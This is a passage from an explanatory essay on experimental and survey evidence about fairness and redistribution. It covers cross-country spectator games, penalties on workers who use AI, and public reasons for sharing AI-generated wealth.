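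The two experiments may disagree because Freyer and Guenther's workers earned money only for their friends, whereas Lu's successful parents kept most of what they earned and their children benefited from having a rich parent. To check whether spectators objected to the parents' decision to give, Lu made the transfer automatic in another version. The results were similar, so Americans apparently objected to some parents having money to pass on when others didn't. In a third experiment, by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom, parents worked for their own children and kept nothing for themselves. According to Lu, it found only a mild dislike of inherited gains.

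AI companies' use of other people's knowledge does not fit either case well. Freyer and Guenther's spectators redistributed less when they believed that the workers wanted the money to go to their own friends. Most people whose writing trained a language model never chose the company that would profit from it, so that reason for accepting the gap does not apply. Cohen, Maltz and Ofek-Shanny ran a closer experiment, with strangers, in 2022, but later researchers disagree about how to describe its result. Freyer and Guenther say spectators treated gains from a stranger's work much like luck, while Lu says they treated them much like the recipient's own earnings. Even a clear result would not account for the fact that the people whose work AI uses are often still alive and could be paid themselves.

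## Do people in different countries judge alike?

Economists have run most fairness experiments in rich Western countries, often on students. But AI companies sell almost everywhere, and a developer that kept a promise to share its wealth with humanity would be sharing it mostly with people outside those countries. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues put the same decision to people in 60 countries, from Norway to Zimbabwe. They collected the answers in 2018, and *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

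### The same decision in 60 countries

The polling company Gallup included the experiment in its World Poll, a regular international survey. It interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 60 countries, where about 80 percent of the world's population lives. The samples were larger in China (over 3,600), India (3,000) and Russia (2,000).

Each respondent acted as a spectator for one pair of workers from an online marketplace. Both workers received the same small payment, and one also had a $6 bonus that the spectator could redistribute. Spectators in every country judged workers from the same pool, and the researchers adjusted the $6 for local prices. Each spectator saw one of three randomly chosen versions of the decision.

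| Version | Who held the bonus at first | Divisions on offer | Average implemented inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | $6 / $0, $4.50 / $1.50 or $3 / $3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | The more productive worker | $6 / $0, $4.50 / $1.50 or $3 / $3 | 0.678 |
| Efficiency | The winner of a lottery, with half of any money moved being lost | $6 / $0, $3.60 / $1.20 or $2 / $2 | 0.417 |

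These averages appear in Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an article on the 2025 working paper. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, gives the same Luck and Merit figures from the published version. An average of 0.366 corresponds to a split of about $4.10 and $1.90, and 0.678 to about $5 and $1.

The middle option scores 0.5 in every version, because $3.60 is three times $1.20 just as $4.50 is three times $1.50. The loss of money doesn't itself change the score, so the average is higher in the Efficiency version only because some people chose a less equal division when equality reduced the total.

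### The source of a gap matters more than the cost of closing it

Learning that the richer worker had performed better raised average inequality by 0.312, or 85 percent. Learning that half of any transfer would be lost raised it by 0.051, or 14 percent. The effect of merit was about six times as large. (The 85 percent is easy to misread. As Mercer (2026) points out in *Merit or luck?*, it does not mean that 85 percent of participants supported unequal pay.)

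Many spectators chose an equal split even though it destroyed $2 of the $6. This is like a tax that wastes half of what it raises, which most economists would regard as very bad. If people think about AI wealth in the same way, a company will persuade more of them to oppose a tax by convincing them it earned the money than by warning that the tax would shrink the total. But spectators knew exactly how much would be lost, and the loss fell on two strangers. Mercer notes that the experiment does not measure how a real tax affects work or investment.

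Merit had a large effect in most of the world, as Bertil Tungodden, one of the four researchers, emphasises in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Science Norway's article on the study. Draft results that Almås and colleagues presented in 2020 showed the smallest effect in India and China and the largest in Canada and Australia.

Personal characteristics hardly affected how much inequality people left overall. In the same draft results, women left 0.013 less inequality than men, and people in cities left 0.011 less than people in the countryside. Education made no significant difference. The effect of merit was 0.259, about twenty times the gap between women and men. Groups that leave the same amount of inequality overall can still react differently to luck and merit. Almås and colleagues found in their 2022 review that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people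 in the same country.

### Countries disagree about luck

Countries differed most over whether a lottery winner should keep the money. The 2020 draft ranked all 60 countries by the average inequality that spectators left in place. In the table, rank 1 means the least inequality and rank 60 the most.

| Country | Rank after a lottery | Rank after a contest of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
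| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| Australia | 6 | 51 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Countries next to each other in such a ranking are often too close to tell apart, but large changes in a country's position are informative. Canadians were among the most willing to undo inequality caused by a lottery, and among the more willing to let a better worker keep the bonus. Bangladeshis accepted a fair amount of inequality from luck, but less inequality from performance than people in any other country. So it makes little sense to call a country egalitarian or tolerant of inequality without saying where the inequality came from.

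Rutar reports that 37 percent of people worldwide hold the meritocratic view, 37 percent the libertarian view and 27 percent the egalitarian view. (These add up to 101 because of rounding.) The researchers inferred the shares by comparing people who saw different versions, as in their study of Americans and Norwegians.

The meritocratic share was highest in Canada (70 percent), Australia (68 percent) and Italy (65 percent). The libertarian share was highest in China (71 percent), Vietnam (64 percent) and Uganda (63 percent). The egalitarian share varied much less, though it was somewhat higher in poorer countries.

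Rutar had guessed that individualist societies would have more libertarians, people who tolerate both kinds of inequality, but the study found the reverse. The share of libertarians was about 30 percentage points lower in the most individualist countries than in the most collectivist ones, and the share of meritocrats was about 40 points higher. Tungodden told Science Norway that he considers meritocracy a Western idea and not a global one.

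He also called Norway "a meritocratic country", despite its reputation abroad for equality. Meritocrats were the largest group of Norwegians in the earlier comparison with the United States.

Bechert and Osberg studied the beliefs about fair pay of 51,582 people in 34 countries and found egalitarian majorities, whereas only about a quarter of the people in the 60-country study were egalitarians. These findings are compatible because the two studies use "egalitarian" differently. Someone who thinks a manager should earn a little more than a factory worker has egalitarian beliefs about pay by most standards, but would count as a meritocrat in the experiment if they gave the better worker $4.50 and the other $1.50. Most people could believe that performance deserves a reward and still want the reward to be modest.

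People in rich Western countries are also more doubtful that the rich in their own country deserve what they have. In the draft results, they were more likely than people in poor countries to attribute inequality to background factors, including luck, innate ability and family opportunities. Worldwide, people think luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. That belief should weaken support for AI fortunes in Canada, where most people are meritocrats, but much less in Vietnam, where most are libertarians.

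### How many people in China accept luck?

Accounts of the 60-country study differ on China, which ranks highest for accepting inequality that comes from luck. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept such inequality. *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the work of Ingvild Almås at the University of Zurich, reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

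In a passage that Rutar quotes from the published article, the researchers write that in China "the large majority choose not to redistribute" when luck causes the inequality. That fits the libertarian share of 71 percent.

The Italian newspaper's worldwide figures of about 50 percent meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians are also doubtful, because they don't fit the average inequality score of 0.366 that the same article reports after a lottery. Only libertarians should leave inequality in place after a lottery, and no one can score more than 1, so if everyone else split the money equally, the average would be below 0.20. An average of 0.366 requires at least 37 percent of spectators to leave some inequality.

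People in China let gaps caused by luck stand far more often than people elsewhere, but it is less clear whether they thought those gaps were fair.

Surveys that ask people directly give a different impression. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a large study in which people in China considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their views of fairness resembled those of Americans, and their support for redistribution matched that of Germans. Science Norway's *Chinese are more right wing than Americans* describes another survey, in which 20 percent of Chinese adults called themselves libertarians and believed that the government should not redistribute income. That share is higher than in the United States but far below 71 percent.

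One explanation is that many people in China don't like to interfere with a division that someone else has already made. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023) tested this in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* by asking students at elite universities in China and France to divide money between two real workers. The starting split was very unequal in some cases and fairly equal in others, and Chinese students left it alone more often than French students in both. Among the students who did move money, the Chinese distinguished between luck and merit and redistributed no less than the French.

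The researchers conclude that the Chinese students were reluctant to make an active choice, perhaps because they had little experience of influencing how wealth is shared. If this is right, many people whom the 60-country study counts as libertarians are meritocrats who left the division of money unchanged.

The evidence doesn't quite prove this. Someone who sincerely believes that a lottery winner should keep the prize will leave every starting split alone, just as a reluctant meritocrat would. Leaving out the students who moved nothing removes both groups, so comparing the remaining students can't show which group was larger. An experiment could separate them by giving neither worker the money at the start, so that every division, including $6 and nothing, would require an active choice.

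It is possible to work out how much reluctance the explanation would need. Let *q* be the share of people who never touch the money, whatever they think is fair, and let *l* be the share of true libertarians among everyone else. The experiment then counts as libertarian a share of

q + (1 − q)·l

If *l* is 20 percent, as in the survey in which people described themselves, *q* would have to be about 64 percent to arrive at 71 percent. Almost two-thirds of Chinese adults would have to be unwilling to change any division, which is possible but seems unlikely. Reluctance more likely explains part of the gap, and some real acceptance of luck explains the rest.

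In Lu's experiment on inherited money, American spectators objected strongly to gains from parents, while Chinese spectators objected only mildly on average. The mild average could mean that most Chinese spectators leave every division as it is and the rest object strongly, or that most object slightly.

Experiments with children as the recipients suggest that attitudes to luck also matter. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes how more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the rewards of two children who had done the same task. Norwegians equalised far more, and it mattered more to them whether merit or chance had decided who got the reward. According to Tungodden, adults in China accepted inequality from luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while hardly anyone in Norway did. His colleague Alexander Cappelen thinks that Chinese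 children learn that inequality is acceptable and keep that belief as adults. The adults who left the children's rewards alone may have been teaching this, though they may also have been reluctant to interfere, like the students in the other experiment.

People may also understand luck differently. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures see meaning in everything that happens and don't believe in mere chance. Someone who thinks a lottery reveals fate or divine favour might think the winner has a real claim to the prize. The researchers plan to study whether religion explains some of the differences. Until they have, the label "libertarian" describes people's choices more than their reasons.

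If many people accept luck as a fair source of income, they may not mind that AI founders started their companies at a lucky time. If instead they are mainly reluctant to disturb an existing division, it matters a great deal who holds shares in AI companies at the start. The same people might defend a public fund that already owned those shares.

### Small-scale societies

Gallup's samples cover whole countries, but almost everyone in them lives in a state with money, schools and markets. Anthropologists and economists had already run simpler games in places where these things matter less. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich et al., 2005) reports on 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer.

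Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. No group behaved as if its members cared only about money. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half and others rejected such offers.

The differences tended to reflect everyday life. Machiguenga families work mostly on their own, while whale hunters work in large crews and share the catch by detailed rules. In Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift can place a person under an obligation, which gives them a reason to refuse it. Across the 15 societies, people offered more where they traded more in markets and gained more from working together.

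In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) studied the question again in 15 populations and added the dictator game. Average gifts ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, to 47 percent in a fishing community on the coast of Colombia. People gave more if they bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it, and if they belonged to a world religion such as Christianity or Islam.

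Players in these games had their own money at stake, so their offers are only a rough guide to what they thought was fair. Still, the games show that splitting money equally with a stranger, which seems like common sense to a student in Zurich, is partly a habit of societies where people deal with strangers every day.

### What children reject

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, looked for the age at which children begin to reject unequal divisions. They tested pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An adult placed sweets for each child on a device, and one child pulled a handle to accept or reject the division. If the child rejected it, neither got anything. In some rounds the child who decided would get one sweet and the other child four, and in other rounds the amounts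 were reversed.

By middle childhood, children in all seven societies studied rejected divisions that gave them less than another child. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. An aversion to getting less than others seems to develop almost everywhere, while refusing an unfair advantage depends more on where a child grows up. Uganda's result suggests that this refusal is not a purely Western trait.

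The children in that experiment had not earned the sweets, so it couldn't show when merit begins to matter. A Norwegian study, *Fairness and the Development of Inequality Acceptance* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2010), let schoolchildren earn money and then divide it. Most of the youngest, who were about 10 or 11, wanted equal shares whatever each child had produced. Older teenagers were much more likely to give more to those who had produced more, but they were no more accepting of inequality caused by luck. Norwegian children therefore acquired meritocratic views during adolescence, in a country where most adults held similar views.

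### From an experiment to a tax

A spectator's choice about how to divide $6 matters to governments mainly if it is related to the taxes that person supports. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) combined experimental games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries. People who behaved as egalitarians, meritocrats or libertarians in the games differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers.

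Harrs and Sterba also found that believing people get rich through merit strongly predicted meritocrats' policy views, but predicted everyone else's less well. This is consistent with the categories describing how people actually think, because only meritocrats need to know where the money came from to judge whether a division is fair.

That makes meritocrats, in principle, the people most open to argument about AI wealth. Evidence that a fortune came from exceptional work, a head start or other people's writing should matter to them. The same evidence should have much less effect in countries with few meritocrats.

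The surveys measured support for policies rather than votes, and people do not vote on inequality alone, but national figures show a similar connection. Almås and colleagues found that fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality both help explain how much governments redistribute, and that concern about efficiency matters less. Spectators redistributed the most in Norway and little in South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world.

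Norwegians may have built a generous welfare state because they dislike inequality caused by luck, or they may dislike such inequality because they grew up in a generous welfare state. Tungodden says the data cannot show which is true, and the evidence from children fits both explanations. The connection also does not hold everywhere. In most countries, people consider the existing gap between rich and poor unfair and want the government to reduce it. The 2020 draft calls the United States the most striking exception, although Americans ranked in the middle of the 60 countries when judging a lottery.

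### Do these views last?

People in the 60-country study answered only once, so it can't show whether anyone's view has changed. Other studies suggest that fairness views shift somewhat with circumstances. *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2015) compared American students who took part in the same experiment before and during the recession. The later students were more selfish and cared more about the total amount of money than about equality.

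In *Solidarity and Fairness in Times of Crisis* (2021), Cappelen, Falch and colleagues asked some Americans about the Covid-19 pandemic before measuring their views and others afterwards. Those reminded of the pandemic first were more willing to put society's problems ahead of their own, but also more tolerant of inequality due to luck. A few questions were enough to shift their views, though the effect probably wears off.

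The larger differences between countries seem more likely to last. Norwegians chose more equal divisions than Americans in both studies that compared them, and adults in Shanghai and Norway differed over children's rewards much as the two national samples had differed over adults' pay. But Gallup finished its interviews four years before ChatGPT appeared, when respondents probably weren't thinking about machines that could do a worker's job. Researchers have only recently asked people in 64 countries how they would share the money such a machine earns.

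## Does the judgment change when AI did the work?

In most of the experiments described so far, the person who ended up with more had either worked for the money or been lucky. With AI, someone can also earn more because a machine did the work. Since 2024, several research teams have tested how people judge that.

Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people which income distribution they preferred in hypothetical scenarios. AI use explained the income differences in only some of the scenarios. People preferred more equal distributions when AI was the explanation, but Vesely and Amaris call the shift "not dramatic" and don't think it justifies a fundamental change in redistributive policy by itself.

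Meritocrats would react this way if AI made an income look less earned. But mentioning AI may also have made people think of lost jobs, and they may have wanted more equality as a kind of insurance.

Studies of political attitudes have mixed results. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some participants direct experience of generative AI. Those participants liked the technology more afterwards and felt no more at risk themselves, yet they supported progressive social policy more strongly. According to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI tend to support redistribution less. This may be because they expect to gain from AI, or because they differ from others in income and education.

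### Paying to destroy a bonus

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would spend their own money to punish someone for using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The researchers first hired 143 people in the UK to count emojis in five grids, paying £1 plus 20p for each correct count. Most of these workers could press a button to see the answer from Google's Gemini model. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand and used only grids that Gemini had counted correctly, so the button always gave the right answer. They recorded how often some workers used it, while others reported the number themselves.

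A second group of 491 people, broadly representative of the UK population, then looked at the same grids and judged workers who had answered all five correctly and earned the full £1 bonus. Each judge had 40 tokens worth 1p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying a worker's bonus. Each token spent removed 5p, so 20 tokens destroyed the whole bonus. Nobody received the destroyed money. Each judge made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them at random.

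Judges destroyed an average of 9.8 percent of the bonus even when the worker had no access to AI. The table shows the results for workers who had access.

| Grids the worker solved with AI | Average share destroyed, use observed | Average share destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

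The more a worker had used AI, the more the judges destroyed, up to about 36 percent for someone who had used it on every grid. But the judges disagreed widely, and half of them destroyed 20 percent or less in that case.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality can explain why a judge might destroy money, but not why AI users lost more. Suppose the judge compares only the two bonuses, and each token by which the worker is ahead bothers the judge by an amount *a*. After spending *n* tokens, the judge has 40 − *n* and the worker has 100 − 5*n*. As long as the worker is still ahead, the judge's satisfaction is

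U = (40 − n) − a(60 − 4n) = 40 − 60a + (4a − 1)n

If *a* is above 0.25, the judge should spend 15 tokens, which leaves both people with 25. But every worker had the same bonus, so the model predicts the same destruction in all 13 cases. (If judges also counted the fixed payments, they had £2.65 and the worker had £2, so they weren't behind at all.)

The workers differed in how they had earned the money. Niszczota and Grützner think that AI users broke a widely held rule that reward should follow effort, even though the experiment let them use AI. Judges rated heavier users as lazier and less competent, and those who thought a worker lazier destroyed more of that worker's money. Judges may have given these ratings partly to justify what they had just done.

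Self-reporting made a statistically significant difference, but only of 2p to 4p. Workers who said they had not used AI lost more than those the judges knew had not, probably because some judges suspected a lie. Workers who admitted using AI on every grid lost less than those the judges could see had done so. The workers also had to report something, whereas many people in an ordinary job would not mention using AI.

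The experiment has several limits. The sums were tiny, and destroying 36 percent of a bonus cost a judge only about 7p. Since only one decision in 13 counted, the expected cost was about half a penny. All the judges lived in the UK. Counting emojis is a trivial task in which the user adds nothing once the machine has given the right answer, and people might be more forgiving about writing or programming, where the user still has decisions to make. Judges could destroy money but not add any, so even careless choices raised the average amount destroyed. Because each judge saw every level of AI use, some may have guessed that they were supposed to react to it.

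The reaction may also fade as more people use language models. Judges who regularly used them increased their punishment less as the worker's use rose, while general enthusiasm for technology made no difference.

### Less pay for the same output

In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 studies in which participants set the pay of workers who had or had not used AI tools. AI users consistently received less. In one comparison using real money, their average bonus was $2.28, 30 percent less than the $3.27 other workers received. In another, it was $0.35, 46 percent less than the $0.65 other workers received.

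An extended version of *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), with 13 studies and 4,956 participants, reports that the pay cut does not depend on how good people think the output is. So a suspicion that AI produces worse work can't be the whole explanation.

Workers who had help from another person did not lose pay, so getting help is not the problem either. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a similar pattern in a study where 1,215 people rated hypothetical employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague. This fits Freyer and Guenther's finding that spectators treated money earned by a friend almost as if the recipient had earned it. People may accept a reward as long as some person made the effort, even if it wasn't the recipient.

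Kim and colleagues attribute the pay cut to the credit that workers receive. In the later version of their paper, they attribute it more specifically to how much effort people think the worker made and how far they see the worker as the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution, which the paper calls agency. Workers who kept control of the creative part of a task recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also protected workers.

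Employers often don't know which parts of the work the worker did and which the AI did. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told The Next Web that when a worker discloses AI use without details, managers seem to assume it reduced the worker's agency (*Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*). A programmer who designed a system and let AI write the code may therefore earn the same reputation as one who pasted the whole assignment into the AI.

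People seem especially likely to judge creative work more harshly when AI was involved. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The researchers tried several ways to reduce the effect, but it persisted.

Some of these penalties may have nothing to do with fairness. An employer might pay AI users less because they look easier to replace, or because the employer doubts that they could do the work alone. In a field experiment on an online labour platform, described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), evaluators gave lower marks to workers who relied more on AI, even though they could see how accurate each worker was. They may have taken reliance on AI as a sign of the worker's own ability. Workers anticipated the lower marks. When they knew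 that an evaluator would see how much they relied on AI, they followed about 14 percent fewer of its recommendations, and their accuracy fell.

### Routine and creative work

A spectator who divides money between two workers has no reason to care whom to hire next, so the spectator design isolates fairness better. Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues adapted it for AI in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*. They presented the design in November 2025 but have not reported results.

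Their workers, all UK residents, do either a routine task, counting the zeros in a grid of numbers, or a creative one, writing a very short children's story about an adventure in space. Only some workers can ask a chatbot for help. Either people or an AI system rates the stories. The researchers then pair workers who did the same task under the same conditions and provisionally give €6 to the better performer and nothing to the other. Before deciding whether to move any money, spectators learn who performed better and, where the chatbot was available, who relied on it more.

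For the routine counting task, the researchers measure reliance on AI by the number of answers a worker got from the chatbot. For stories, they measure how closely the text resembles the chatbot's most similar answer. They expect AI use not to change how much inequality spectators accept in counting, where AI is a useful tool, but to reduce it in storytelling, where using AI may look like cheating. They also expect spectators to accept less inequality when an AI system rated the stories.

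The averages could hide a strong reaction. Suppose spectators leave an inequality of 0.5 between storytellers who had no chatbot, but when a chatbot is available, they leave 0.4 if the winner relied on it more and 0.6 if the loser did. If each case makes up half of the pairs, the average is still 0.5 and AI seems not to matter. The researchers could avoid this by reporting the two cases separately.

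In *An Experimental Investigation of AI Fairness in Education*, Cartwright and colleagues (2024) describe a related experiment on whether permission matters. They planned to have 200 to 400 students judge two hypothetical classmates, one who used AI for a piece of writing and received 600 points, and one who did not use it and received none. The rules encouraged AI, banned it, forced one student to use it or left the choice open, and the writing was for a scholarship or for practice. The researchers have not posted results either. Someone who objects to AI only when the rules forbid it is objecting to cheating, and would not object to an AI company that obeyed the law.

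### From users to owners

All these experiments concern people who use AI, but AI wealth goes mostly to people who own AI companies. A worker who presses a button instead of counting emojis gets paid for a task that others expected the worker to do in person. The button's owner never agreed to do that task, and earns money because other people want to use the button.

Many people probably judge what someone deserves partly by that person's own effort and ideas, and would probably apply the same standard to owners. If so, shareholders who contributed only money will find it harder than the engineers who built the system to convince the public that they deserve their share. The shareholders could still point to the risk they took, which many people consider a fair reason for unequal results.

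The judges were destroying money, which helped nobody, while a tax would give it to someone, so the 36 percent is not evidence of support for a tax of that size. It also doesn't show that people want to punish AI companies. The judges' reaction to users might even favour owners. An employer who thinks a chatbot wrote the report may give the credit to the people who built the chatbot, so the belief that lowers the user's pay could strengthen the company's claim.

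People also seem to judge income from market demand more leniently than income from pure chance. *Skill-Biased Inequality and Redistributive Preferences* (Sartor and Yusof, 2023) describes a design in which workers were randomly assigned one of two tasks. A computer matched each pair of workers with a buyer who wanted only one of the two skills, so one worker earned $6 and the other nothing. In another version, a coin flip decided who got the $6. Workers could not influence the result in either version.

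Yusof and Sartor (2025), in *Market luck*, found that Americans accepted more inequality when it came from the buyer's demand than when it came from a coin flip. Results from France and China pointed in the same direction, though the size of the effect varied. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2023) gives automation as a real-life example of market luck. If people are equally lenient towards owners, they may object less to AI fortunes than lottery experiments suggest. But both workers in each pair had done some work, which is not true of every shareholder.

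An experiment could test the step from users to owners directly. Spectators would again judge pairs in which one person received $6 and the other nothing. In some pairs, the person with the money would have used a tool to do a task. In others, that person would have owned the tool and let it do the task without working. The tool would be an AI system in half of each group and ordinary software in the other half. If *I* is the average implemented inequality, the penalty for AI is

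P = I(ordinary software) − I(AI)

Researchers would calculate *P* once for users and once for owners. Evidence about users would be a good guide to how people judge owners if the two values were similar, but not if *P* were clearly positive for users and close to zero for owners. The comparison with ordinary software matters because some people may dislike all income from ownership, whatever technology produces it.

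Such an experiment would need about 640 spectators in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two penalties at the usual 5 percent significance level. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to moving 30 cents of the $6. This calculation assumes that the standard deviation of implemented inequality is 0.45.

The researchers could then vary how the owner got the tool. Some owners would win it in a lottery, some would buy it with money they could lose, and some would build it by writing its instructions. In another version, the tool would take over a task that the other person had been doing for pay. Spectators could also be allowed to give part of the $6 to someone whose writing was used to train the tool. This would show whether spectators who take money from an owner want it to go to the person the tool replaced or to the writer.

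## Why do people say AI wealth should be shared, and with whom?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents the results of a worldwide survey from February 2026. The organisation ran it with the Windfall Trust, both nonprofits, as the eighth round of the Global Dialogues series. When respondents gave their reason for sharing the benefits of AI, 46 percent said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent wanted payment for personal data that companies had used without consent.

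Each reason implies a different group of recipients. The table shows what that means for a fund of $100 billion.

| Reason for sharing | Who has a claim | Number of people | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human knowledge | Everyone alive | 8 billion | $12.50 |
| Shared knowledge, with one country keeping the money | Citizens of a country the size of the United States | 340 million | About $294 |
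| Compensation for lost jobs | Displaced workers | 5 million | $20,000 |
| Payment for data | People whose data trained the models | Unknown | Depends on what each person supplied |

These payments would use up the whole fund. If the fund kept its capital and paid out 4 percent a year, the three amounts would fall to 50 cents, about $12 and $800 a year. So the reason for sharing can matter more to a recipient than the size of the fund. A displaced worker would get more from a $1 billion fund for displaced workers than from a $100 billion fund for everyone.

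### Who took part

The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's website, describes recruitment in earlier rounds. Prolific aimed to match each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. Where participants were hard to find, anyone in the region could join until the places ran out, so a single country could supply most of its region's answers. Participants answered in one of seven languages, gave reasons in their own words, and voted on statements that others had written.

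The survey's organisers report 1,041 participants in 64 countries, but their check of the sample covers only 904. Simpson, who compared the survey with government AI strategies, reports 1,023 participants in 62 countries. The counts probably differ because analysts excluded different respondents. All participants had reliable internet access, 67 percent were under 35, and 98 percent encountered AI at least once a week.

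The organisers measure how well a sample matches the world with an index that Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, define as

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* is a group's share of the sample, *q* is its share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose 40 percent of the world's adults were under 35, against 67 percent of the sample. The index for these two age groups would be 1 − ½(0.27 + 0.27) = 0.73, because 27 percent of the participants would have to be replaced with older people. The Collective Intelligence Project scores the eighth round at 0.998 for gender but only 0.296 for country, gender and age combined. That is the lowest combined score of the seven rounds it lists, and a sample of 1,000 could at best reach about 0.79.

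Analysts can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but then a few answers stand for very many people. In an average round, weighting by country, gender and age leaves about as much precision as a random sample of 189 people. At that size, the margin of error on the 14-point lead of shared knowledge over lost jobs would be about 12 points. The lead is therefore probably real if smartphone users in Lagos and villagers who have never been online think alike about AI wealth, but weighting can't test whether they do.

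The regional results are much less reliable. In Europe, 41 percent chose compensation for lost jobs and 39 percent chose shared knowledge. If the organisers used the same regional quotas as before, Europe supplied about 95 people, so the gap is about two people. In the Middle East and North Africa, 50 percent chose compensation. The organisers suggest that high youth unemployment explains this, which is plausible but untested.

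Sponsors can also influence a survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page invites outside organisations to contribute questions, and the Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* calls for a global dividend system in its title. But the organisers published many results that were awkward for supporters of dividends.

### Knowledge as a common inheritance

The political writer Thomas Paine made the classic argument for common inheritance in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. In his view, a farmer who cultivated a field owned the improvement but not the land itself, so landowners owed everyone else rent. He proposed taxing inheritances to collect this rent and paying £15 to each person at 21 and £10 a year to everyone aged 50 or over. He considered these payments a right rather than charity.

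Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, extended the argument from land to knowledge and institutions in 2000. He compared incomes in rich and poor countries. If people everywhere are about equally able and hard-working, then most of a rich country's income must come from the society its people were born into. That share is

1 − (income per person in poor countries) / (income per person in rich countries)

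Simon estimated that about 90 percent of income in rich societies comes from social capital, such as accumulated knowledge. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, reports that output per person in high-income countries is 28 times that in low-income countries after adjusting for prices, which would make the share about 96 percent. Simon suggested a flat income tax of 70 percent in the United States. Half of the revenue would pay for existing government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

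Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made a historical version of the argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on economist Robert Solow's 1957 estimate that technical change explained seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. Workers in 1949 produced more than their grandparents mainly because they had inherited better methods, not because they were much more diligent. The argument fits AI unusually well because companies train their models directly on the written record of what earlier people worked out.

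If nobody alive today produced that record, the public may have no better claim to it than the companies do. The record would then resemble the money in a dictator game, which nobody has earned, and most people think an equal split of such money is fair.

A stronger objection is that many people can use the same knowledge at once, unlike land. Nobody else can plant a field that a farmer has fenced off, but everyone can still use calculus after a company trains a model on calculus textbooks, so the company has taken nothing for which it might owe rent. It does keep people from freely using the model, but it built the model itself. Paine's argument therefore doesn't transfer easily to AI. Simon's does, because it rests on the claim that people's own effort explains little of their income. But that claim applies to a plumber's wages as much as to a founder's shares, so it is a better argument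 for taxing all high incomes than for a special claim on AI companies.

It's also unclear why the inheritance should be shared only within one country, as Simon proposed. A country's courts and roads mostly serve the people who live there, but algebra came from Babylon, India, Persia and elsewhere. If a fund is justified by shared human knowledge, there is little reason to exclude the descendants of the people who developed that knowledge.

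### Compensation for lost jobs

The argument for compensation is that those who gain from AI should first cover the losses of those it harms. Suppose an insurer saves $50,000 a year by replacing a claims clerk with AI, and the clerk finds another job that pays $15,000 a year less. The insurer could cover the clerk's entire loss and still be $35,000 a year better off. If it pays nothing, the clerk is worse off because of a change that benefited others.

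This reason probably appeals to people partly because they are worried about their own jobs. Six in ten respondents knew someone who had lost a job to automation. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 40 percent thought their own job was likely to be automated within ten years, while only 21 percent thought it should be.

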